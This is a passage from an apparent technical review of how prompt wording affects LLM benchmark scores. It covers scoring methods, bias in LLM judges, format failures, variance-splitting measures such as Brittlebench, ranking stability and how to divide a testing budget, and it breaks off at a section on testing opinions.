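| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge helped a great deal on ARC-Challenge, but the ranking of the open models on GPQA still depended heavily on the template. Adding the three commercial models raises the GPQA figure to 0.90, presumably because models that differ greatly in ability are easy to rank under any wording. The experiment is therefore less reassuring for someone choosing between similar models.

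It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge. In the multiple-choice tests, conventional scoring compared probabilities, while the judge read a written reply. Letting the models write their answers may have been enough, even with a simpler scorer. The MATH results suggest this, because rankings were as stable as with the judge when software extracted the final expression from the written solution and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. But the MATH templates differed only mildly, mostly in headings such as "Problem" and "Task", although the solved examples in the prompt changed too.

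Sclar and colleagues saw more large changes in accuracy when they matched written output than when they scored likelihoods, so likelihood scoring isn't always the less stable method. The templates used by Hua and colleagues may explain why their results differ. Five of their 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a set phrase around the answer, and four number the options instead of lettering them. Both changes affect what the model writes first, which is where likelihood scoring is most vulnerable.

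Better scoring also lowered the measured sensitivity of older models, so the low sensitivity isn't explained by the use of newer ones. For Llama 2 7B, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Conventional scoring had evidently missed many correct answers.

### Individual answers still change

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their human check gives a reason to limit that conclusion to average scores. Three students marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 86% on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA, where the model got the other 24 questions right with some templates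 and wrong with others.

Hua and colleagues present these rates as evidence that templates have little effect. But a question counts as stable even if the model always gets it wrong, so the share of questions answered correctly under every template is lower than these rates. Some apparent flips may come from the marking, particularly on NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed. They agreed closely on GPQA, so most of the flips there are probably real.

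Accuracy can stay flat while answers flip because gains and losses cancel out. If a new template corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the score doesn't move. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same pattern in newer models, although they added irrelevant text to the prompt instead of rewording it. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question and collected 20 answers with such text and 20 without. An LLM judge marked all the answers. To describe the result they used the average change in accuracy, which can cancel out, and the average *size* of the change per question, which can't:

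instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|

Here Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question *i*, and *N* is the number of questions. Chance alone would make the measured effect positive, so they estimated how large it would be if the added text made no difference and subtracted that amount.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average, but its instability was 4.6 points, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an average change of 0.3 points, an instability of 2.4 and a fall of 10.0 on the worst tenth. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a tester can't list the fragile ones in advance. These models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the problem somewhat.

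*Flaw or Artifact?* is therefore best read as showing that poor scoring caused much of the reported variation in benchmark averages, which matters for leaderboards. But even when the average is stable, someone who asks a question once can get a wrong answer because of how they worded it. Decomposing the variance in correctness can directly measure how much the correctness of an answer depends on the question's wording.

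### The judge's own prompt

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on that prompt's wording and examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, isolated the effect of the examples by changing only those and keeping the answers fixed. A video model had answered 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each answer matched the reference, with four solved examples in its prompt. Two people had marked the same answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

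| Verdicts in the judge's examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (set one) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (set two) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | | | 63.5% |

(The wrong verdicts are for NExT-QA, out of 200.)

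With mostly-Yes examples, the judge accepted 86.0% of the NExT-QA answers, while the human markers accepted 56.5%. Mostly-No examples produced no matching fall. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to answer Yes, so Yes examples strengthen this tendency while No examples only offset it. They didn't record the probabilities needed to test this explanation, which combines a judge's leniency with the bias towards frequent labels that Zhao and colleagues found in classifiers.

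The evidence is narrow because it comes from one small judge and a single Yes-heavy set of examples, which also contained a different mix of question types from the other sets. A comparison using one example at a time also found higher scores with Yes examples, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. But the answering model saw those examples too, so its answers may have changed.

The judge gave 73 wrong verdicts with the mostly-Yes examples and between 63 and 82 with the others. Balancing the examples made the total score look right because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out, but the individual verdicts were not much more accurate.

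A judge this inaccurate can hide prompt sensitivity. Suppose it accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and these shares are the same for every variant. A variant with true accuracy *a* then gets a score of *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*, and the measured difference between two variants with accuracies *a* and *b* is (*a* − *b*)(*t* − *f*). With the mostly-Yes examples, the judge accepted 106 of the 113 answers that the human markers accepted and 66 of the 87 that they rejected. So *t* is 0.94, *f* is 0.76, and a real difference of ten points would be measured as 1.8 points. Even with the mostly-No examples, it would be measured as only 3.6 points.

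A small spread under an LLM judge is good evidence of a stable model only if the judge is accurate. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* agreed fairly well with the human markers, with a kappa of 0.92 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, so the NarrativeQA results are weaker evidence.

Judges can also add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own ARC-Challenge answers, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them. The choice of judge made little difference for the other six models.

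Hua and colleagues changed the judge model but didn't reword its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judges five wordings of each prompt. When the judges rated the correctness of an answer from 1 to 5, the kappa between wordings averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Repeating an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89 across their tests. This kind of kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, which makes the judges look less consistent than they would on a yes-or-no question. The wording also affected how four models ranked on questions from SQuAD, with rank positions changing in 43.3% of comparisons. Each ranking used only 100 examples, so models of similar quality could easily trade places.

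In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) accounted for chance more carefully. They gave 25 judges two wordings of the same instruction, ran each wording twice, and subtracted each judge's disagreement between runs of the same wording from its disagreement between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the loss on the next task, which suggests that ratings are more sensitive to wording than choices between two answers. A yes-or-no comparison with a reference answer is probably among the easier tasks for a judge, but the judges differed enough from one another to justify testing the one in use.

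Software can also misread the judge's verdict. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, quote a question with lettered options and then take the first A or B in the judge's reply as its verdict. If the judge starts by answering the quoted question, the software may record that answer as the verdict.

### When a format failure is a real failure

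Some replies contain the right answer but break the prompt's rules about format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests, with five variants of each. Where the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the variants often led the models to write conversational prose. About 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng say the other 78% or so left the set of permitted answers, but that share would also include any replies that named a wrong label. A prose reply breaks the format rules only if the variant still asked for a bare label.

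In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured format and content separately. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the category, a short quotation and a list of three telling phrases. The results for Qwen2.5 7B depended heavily on what the scorer counted.

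| Measure, Qwen2.5 7B | Original prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains readable JSON | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Meets the full set of content rules | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Same category as with the original | | 94.1% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

Chance doesn't explain the collapse, since the original prompt produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items. In one example, the model correctly chose "Sports" under paraphrase 1 but left out the brackets around the three phrases, so a program couldn't read the reply.

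Maiti and Chowdhury describe the four prompts as having identical requirements, but their wording suggests a simpler cause for some of these failures. The original and paraphrase 2 both ask for a "valid" JSON object and require the phrases to form a list. Paraphrases 1 and 3, the two that failed, do neither. The missing words can't explain every result, because Llama 3 8B did badly with paraphrase 2 and well with paraphrase 3. Mistral 7B and Hermes 3 produced readable JSON at least 96% of the time with every version.

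A format failure should count as a failure when every variant clearly asks for the format and something depends on it. If a program sends the model's JSON to a database, an unreadable reply is useless even if the category is right. The fairest way to score it is to run the reply through that program, including any repairs or retries it makes. But if the test is whether the model can classify news, a reply with the right category should count as correct even if it's missing a bracket. Reporting the rates of format failures and wrong categories separately avoids having to choose, and shows whether the remedy is a better format instruction or a better model.

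### Choosing a scorer

It is usually best to start by letting the model write its reply, because the tester can save the text and score it again by another method. If the spread between variants shrinks when a second scorer is used on the same replies, the difference comes from scoring. Checking a sample of replies by hand will show which scorer is more accurate. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Molfese and colleagues in which scoring methods disagreed by more than ten points on the same benchmark, so scoring twice is worth the small extra effort.

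Rules work well for answers with a checkable form, such as numbers and formulas. They also work for multiple choice if the tester counts how many replies to each variant match no pattern. A variant with many unmatched replies needs a better pattern before its accuracy can be interpreted. Likelihood scoring is still useful for models that can't yet follow instructions and for studying the probabilities themselves, as long as the permitted answers hold most of the probability under every variant.

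Free-form answers usually need an LLM judge. The judge's prompt should include a reference answer, ask for a yes-or-no verdict and be the same for all variants. If it contains examples, they should include as many rejections as acceptances. Human checks of the verdicts should cover replies from every variant, because a judge that is accurate on short answers may be less accurate on the longer ones produced by another wording.

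Using several wordings of the judge's prompt can also help, but the evidence for elaborate voting schemes is weak. Subasic and colleagues got the closest match to human ratings by keeping only verdicts that more than half of the five wordings supported. This excludes the disputed cases, which are likely to be the hardest. When they used an average for those cases, the method did better than plain averaging on one dataset and slightly worse on two.

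## Measuring how much the wording matters

After scoring, a tester has a table with a row for each item and a column for each variant, where each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Measures of prompt sensitivity summarize this table in different ways and can give very different results. In the invented example below, a model answers four items, A to D, under four variants. It always gets A right and D wrong. It gets B wrong and C right under variant 1, and the reverse under the other three.

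| Item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Scores and flips

Several measures use only the bottom row. The mean of the variants' scores estimates how well the model does with a typical wording, and the worst score shows how much an unlucky wording could lower performance. The spread (best score minus worst) depends on only two variants and tends to grow as the tester adds variants. The standard deviation uses every variant and doesn't tend to grow with their number, so it is easier to compare between studies.

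In the example, the spread and the standard deviation are both zero, although the answers to B and C depend on the wording.

The flip rate measures this as the share of items that the model gets right under some variants and wrong under others, which is half of the items here. Like the spread, it grows with the number of variants, because each new wording is another chance for an item's result to change. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that the share of questions with the same answer under every wording fell with each paraphrase they added, up to five.

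*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem by comparing variants in pairs. For each item, its measure takes the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, then averages over items. For B, variant 1 differs from each of the other three variants, which accounts for three of the six pairs, so the share is 0.5. The same is true for C. The average over the four items is 0.25, so for a random item and two different random variants, there is a one in four chance that exactly one answer is right. Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model robust if this number is below 0.1.

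None of these measures registers a change from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, designed an index that does, because it ignores correctness altogether. They collect the model's reply *y*ⱼ to each variant *x*ⱼ, then calculate how much the probability of that reply changes when another variant *x*ᵢ takes the place of *x*ⱼ:

ψ = (1 / *N*(*N* − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)|

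Here *N* is the number of variants and *L*ⱼ is the length of the reply in tokens. POSIX is the average of ψ over all items. It resembles Liu and Chu's measure but uses the model's own replies instead of the right answer, so it works for open-ended requests.

POSIX requires the probability of a given reply after a different prompt, which a service that returns only text can't supply. It can also be high when replies differ in wording but agree in meaning. This may partly explain why Llama 2 7B's POSIX on MMLU was 1.12 for changes of template and only 0.16 for paraphrases, since a new template can easily change the form of a reply.

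Both indices fell in most tests when the prompt contained even one solved example.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Brittlebench to separate the effects of item difficulty and prompt wording on whether a model answers correctly. Their paper, revised in October 2026, splits the variance in correctness between the two.

Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be the 1 or 0 for item *i* under variant *j*. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of variants under which the model gets item *i* right, and *p* the share of right answers in the whole table. Then each cell's distance from the overall average has two parts:

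*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p* = (*p*ᵢ − *p*) + (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

The next step is to square both sides and average over all cells. The cross term, 2(*p*ᵢ − *p*)(*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), disappears because the distances *Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ add up to zero within each item. What remains is

total variance = average of (*p*ᵢ − *p*)² + average of (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)²

The first part comes from differences in difficulty between items, and the second from the wording. The brittleness share is the second part divided by the total. Because every cell is 0 or 1, the total is *p*(1 − *p*), and the second part is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all items.

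In the example, *p* is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The item part is (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5²)/4, or 0.156. Items A and D add nothing to the wording part, and B and C each add 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The wording part is therefore (0.1875 + 0.1875)/4, or 0.094. The brittleness share is 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%, even though every variant has the same score.

When answers are simply right or wrong, ProSA's index is the wording part multiplied by 2*V*/(*V* − 1), where *V* is the number of variants (0.094 × 8/3 = 0.25). Apart from this factor, the two measures differ only in that Romanou and colleagues divide by the total variance, which can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a strong model always gets 96 of 100 items right and gets the other four right under half of the wordings. Its wording variance is 0.01 and its total variance 0.0196, so its brittleness share is 51%.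 A weaker model that always gets 40 items right and 40 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right under half of the wordings, has a share of only 20%, although five times as many of its answers depend on the wording. The share is therefore best reported with the wording variance or the flip rate.

Chance is a third source of variance, because runs of the same prompt can differ. If the tester runs each variant several times, the same method separates this variance from the effects of item difficulty and wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so their estimate of wording's effect includes any variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound.

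### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

Their changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Additions include a persona or an emotional phrase. The fourth group is paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote using new vocabulary, new sentence structure or both. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, caused by the most harmful change in each group when the prompt contains no solved examples.

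| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardizing their language.

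Word-level changes hurt every model, but the changes were severe. The typing-error setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered, and the change that hurt Claude most inserted up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. An LLM judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer. Still, few people type this way, so the drops in performance are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of what users experience.

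The large padding effects came mostly from quotation marks, and they may partly reflect how answers were scored. Models had to put their answer inside tags, and the software counted only a letter inside them. When the prompt contained solved examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. A score of 10.7% is well below what guessing would give, so the model probably often failed to put an answer in the tags. The abstract's main figure, a drop of about 21%, matches the same model's result with quotation marks and no solved examples.

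The commercial models weren't consistently steadier than the open ones. Averaged over the four groups, Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest drop of the eight models (2.6 points), but GPT-5 lost 5.1 points, more than Qwen3 32B (3.6) or Llama 3.3 70B (4.2). Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and its original accuracy was below that of Qwen3 32B, so the result doesn't show GPT-5 at its best. The averages are also uncertain because there were only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase drop runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

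The brittleness share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was also above half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that models now know these subjects about equally well, so the remaining differences come from wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing could explain its high share just as well. If a model guesses anew under each variant, it has about the same chance of being right on every item, so nearly all the variance is assigned to wording.

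Step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced how much accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost when the wording changed. Romanou and colleagues tested the model with and without reasoning under three word-level changes: typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a drop of 2.38 points. The comparison excluded questions where the software couldn't find an answer in the reply, so it did not test whether reasoning prevents format failures. GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated the reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors, which fits the explanation that reasoning can't fully repair a prompt if the errors affect the reasoning too.

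Changes to programming problems had much larger effects, but these are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording. On HumanEval, where models complete short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the errors into their code, for instance by writing a variable name with a space in the middle, which made the program fail. A stray space can change the meaning of code, though it is harmless in ordinary prose. A test that inserts spaces only into the English description would measure sensitivity to wording more fairly.

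Brittlebench's shares also depend on which changes the tester includes. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise every share. A model's share can therefore be compared only with other models' shares under the same changes.

### Why averages move less than answers

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that average accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. This seems to contradict Brittlebench, which attributes more than half of the MMLU variance to wording.

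Part of the difference comes from the variants, since Messing required all of them to keep the same task, inserted question and answer format. The percentages also differ because Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual answers, while Messing splits the uncertainty in the average score. In the invented example, wording accounts for 37.5% of the variance of individual answers but none of the uncertainty in the average score, because B and C flip in opposite directions and the average stays at 50%.

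Flips usually cancel to some extent, and they cancel more completely when a test has more items. Suppose the wording variance is 0.05 and each item flips independently of the others. In a test of 250 items, the standard deviation of the score across variants is √(0.05/250), or 1.4 points, and the best and worst of 100 variants will typically be about seven points apart. In a test of 14,000 items, they will be about one point apart, even though the model is just as sensitive on each item.

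This may explain a result from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), who ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. The spread was fairly small when they averaged scores over all 57 subjects, but around ten points within single subjects for most models. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, or roughly 250 per subject, so independent flips could account for much of both figures. A spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of items and variants.

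In Sadrieh's experiments, the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular item accounted for 54% of the variability per item on average, more than any other source. The same template was rarely the best or worst for every item. Sadrieh concludes that item-level variance measures brittleness better than the worst template's score does. This is right for anyone who cares about single answers, but the standard deviation across variants is a reasonable measure if only the benchmark average matters.

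### Choosing a statistic for the purpose

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right summary depends on why someone is running the test. A company that will embed one fixed instruction in its product can search for the best wording, so it should compare models by their highest score. A developer announcing a new model should report the average over many paraphrases. For a product such as a chatbot, where the model has to cope with prompts that users write, they propose a combined score:

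combined score = highest × (1 − (highest − average))

Suppose one model scores 90% with its best wording and 60% on average, while another scores 80% and 75%. The first has the higher best score, but the second has the higher average and the higher combined score, 0.76 to 0.63. The combined score is a convenient compromise, but it doesn't account for how much harm a bad answer does in a particular product or how the model performs with its worst wording.

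The highest score needs particular care because it is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a different random sample of 100 items. The best of them will score about 79% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the winning prompt on new items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes between evaluations, especially small ones. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a margin for uncertainty.

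Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for reporting how a model performs on the worst phrasing of each request. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small set of everyday tasks, and people reviewed and corrected them. A GPT-4 model compared each of the tested model's replies with a reference reply from GPT-4, so a score of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 32.2% with the original requests, 29.2% on average across phrasings, 9.4% with the worst phrasings and 54.9% with the best.

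To get the 9.4%, Cao and colleagues appear to have picked the worst of the 11 phrasings separately for each request, then averaged over requests, so no single style of prompting would have produced that score. In the invented example, the same procedure gives a worst case of 25%, since only A is right under every variant, and a best case of 75%, although each variant scores 50%. Taking the lowest of 11 scores also picks up any noise in the judge's verdicts. The figure is still useful as a lower bound for a user who chooses badly every time, but it isn't comparable to a worst-template score such as FormatSpread's.

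The worst phrasings were hard to predict. Almost none were the worst for all seven models, and even models within the Llama family shared the same worst phrasing only 2% of the time. Neither a model's internal states nor the probability it assigned to the prompt text reliably identified its worst phrasings. A tester therefore can't reuse a list of one model's weak wordings for another.

### Comparing models

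Prompt wording matters for a comparison between models only if it affects their scores differently. Suppose one model scores 70%, 74% and 66% under three wordings, and another scores 68%, 72% and 64%. Each model's scores span eight points, but the first model is always two points ahead. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) similarly separates variance that shifts all scores together from variance that changes their order, in ratings of language learners' replies. Only the second kind matters for a ranking, so a tester should calculate the difference between two models' scores under each wording and measure how much that difference varies.

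Mizrahi and colleagues measured how far rankings agree across paraphrases, using 20 models and 39 tasks. Language models wrote most of the instructions, and people checked them, leaving around 200 valid paraphrases per task. To compare many rankings at once, they used Kendall's *W*. If *m* variants each rank *n* models and *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, with an average of *R̄*, then

*W* = 12 Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

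*W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. In one case, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5 Large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5 XL by 46.

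Some of this disagreement probably comes from the test. Each score rested on 100 items, so a few answers could reverse the ranking of two similar models. The reasoning tasks were scored by exact string matching, and *Flaw or Artifact?* showed that rigid scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording. Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of 25 tasks had a pair of paraphrases whose rankings mostly disagreed. But 175 paraphrases make over 15,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is weak evidence about a typical one.

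More recent studies seem to conflict on how stable rankings are. In Brittlebench, a single change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times and tested 34 models on the results. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, and 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers from the same model. Yet Kendall's τ between the rankings on the original questions and on the paraphrases was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

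These results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. The 63% includes any change in order, even two neighbours swapping places. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, and if there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 still leaves about 28 of them in the opposite order, which is a changed ranking by Brittlebench's standard.

The models also differed more widely in Lunardi and colleagues' study, with average accuracy ranging from 24%, about chance, to 87%. A paraphrase is unlikely to put a model that guesses ahead of one that gets most questions right. The 63% comes from only six open models, three of which averaged between 76% and 82%. A high τ across all 34 models also doesn't show that the order of the best ones is stable, since the top five were only four points apart.

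Lunardi and colleagues also smoothed out much of the wording effect by ranking each model on its median score across 1,000 random mixtures of wordings. For each mixture, they chose a version of each question separately. Romanou and colleagues instead applied one kind of change to a whole benchmark, so any drop in a model's score from that change still counted in the ranking. The average Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, so the paraphrases changed the ranking about as much as two or three such swaps.

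The 63% would be easier to interpret if Romanou and colleagues had also rerun the unchanged benchmarks to see how often the order changes by chance. For now, the evidence supports trusting large gaps between models under ordinary paraphrasing. A gap of a point or two needs a test with several wordings, whichever study one prefers.

### How many variants and runs

A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it among items, variants and repeated runs. Messing's model, simplified here to a single language model without a judge, shows what each of them buys. If the test uses *N* items, each under *V* variants with *R* runs, the variance of the average score is

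σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(variant)/*V* + σ²(item × variant)/*NV* + σ²(run)/*NVR*

The second term, which measures how much whole variants differ in difficulty, is the important one because adding items doesn't reduce it. The table compares four ways of allocating 10,000 answers, assuming that variants have a standard deviation of three points and that the variances for items, for combinations of item and variant, and for runs are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.03.

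| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 10,000 items, one variant, one run | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 items, one variant, ten runs | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 items, ten variants, one run each | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 items, divided equally among ten variants | 1.1 points |

The last design is the most precise because it uses as many items as possible without relying on one wording. It can't measure flips, though, since each item appears only once. To measure the brittleness share, a tester has to give the model at least some items under several variants.

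The usual confidence interval for a benchmark score accounts only for the sampling of items. In the first design, it would imply a standard error of about half a point, when the actual error is three points. Messing's simulations show that this problem gets worse as a benchmark grows, because adding items narrows the interval while the score still depends on one wording.

The best way to divide the budget depends on the test. On MMLU, where the wording effect was small, Messing's method used the budget for new items first and added prompt variants only after the items ran out. With larger budgets, its error was half that of a test with a single prompt. Running each prompt three times was the worst option, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors likely to vary in use, followed by a larger test designed around whichever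 factor turns out to matter.

Separating the effect of wording from chance variation takes repeated runs, such as the three per condition in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), but not every item has to be repeated. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide a fixed number of outputs between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower confidence intervals than random sampling with the same number of outputs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

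About ten variants is a sensible start for estimating an average and a standard deviation. Cao and colleagues found that ten paraphrases gave a stable estimate of the variation in their benchmark. The estimate is still rough, since a standard deviation from ten variants is typically off by about a quarter. Ten are also too few to find the worst case reliably. If they are drawn at random, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none comes from the worst 5% of wordings.

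Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval for that problem. It estimates the scores of a large set of prompts from a small part of the full table. The tester first chooses which cells to fill, so that every prompt and every item gets about the same number of answers. PromptEval then fits a model borrowed from educational testing:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ describes how well prompt *i* works and βⱼ how hard item *j* is. The fitted model predicts the empty cells, and combining the predictions with the real answers gives an estimated score for each prompt. More complex versions predict θᵢ from features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or embedding, so that the answers to one prompt also affect the estimates for similar prompts.

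On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates from about 28,000 answers, as many as it takes to run two templates in full. Running all 100 would take 1.4 million. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, and estimating the extreme percentiles took considerably more.

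PromptEval can't replace an item-level measure. Its formula assumes that a better prompt improves the chances on every item, so it can't represent an item like C, which the model gets right only under a variant that makes it get B wrong. Such effects tend to cancel in a prompt's total score, so the method can estimate scores well even if the assumption is false. But a brittleness share calculated from the predicted cells would miss much of the brittleness.

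### What to report

A published result should include the average score and standard deviation across variants, along with the numbers of variants, items and runs. The worst score is useful if readers also know whether it comes from a single variant or combines the worst wording of each item. If people will rely on the model's answers to individual questions, the report should also include the flip rate or the wording variance, compared with the disagreement between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt.

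A tester might write: "Accuracy averaged 71% over 12 paraphrases, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a lowest score of 68%. On 1,000 items, 14% of answers changed between right and wrong for a random pair of paraphrases, compared with 5% for two runs of the same prompt." The second sentence shows that rewording the prompt changes many individual answers, even though average accuracy stays nearly the same. To compare two models, the tester would add the average difference in accuracy, its confidence interval, and the number of paraphrases on which each model scored higher.

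Researchers should publish their prompt variants, the scoring rule and the complete table of answers. Others can then leave out a variant that changes the question, or calculate a different statistic, without paying to run the models again.

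## Testing opinions, values and safety-related behaviour

The accuracy measures described so far need an answer key, and a question such as whether university should be free doesn't have one. Tests of opinions and values therefore usually measure consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when a tester rewords the question. Consistency is a weaker standard than accuracy, because a model that answers "Yes" to everything is perfectly consistent.

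It is also harder to say which rewordings should leave the answer unchanged. The boiling point of water doesn't depend on who is asking, but someone who asks for advice and adds that they feel desperate has given relevant information, so a gentler reply would be reasonable. It would be more worrying if the model's judgement about whether the person was in the wrong also changed.

### Belief questions compared with factual ones

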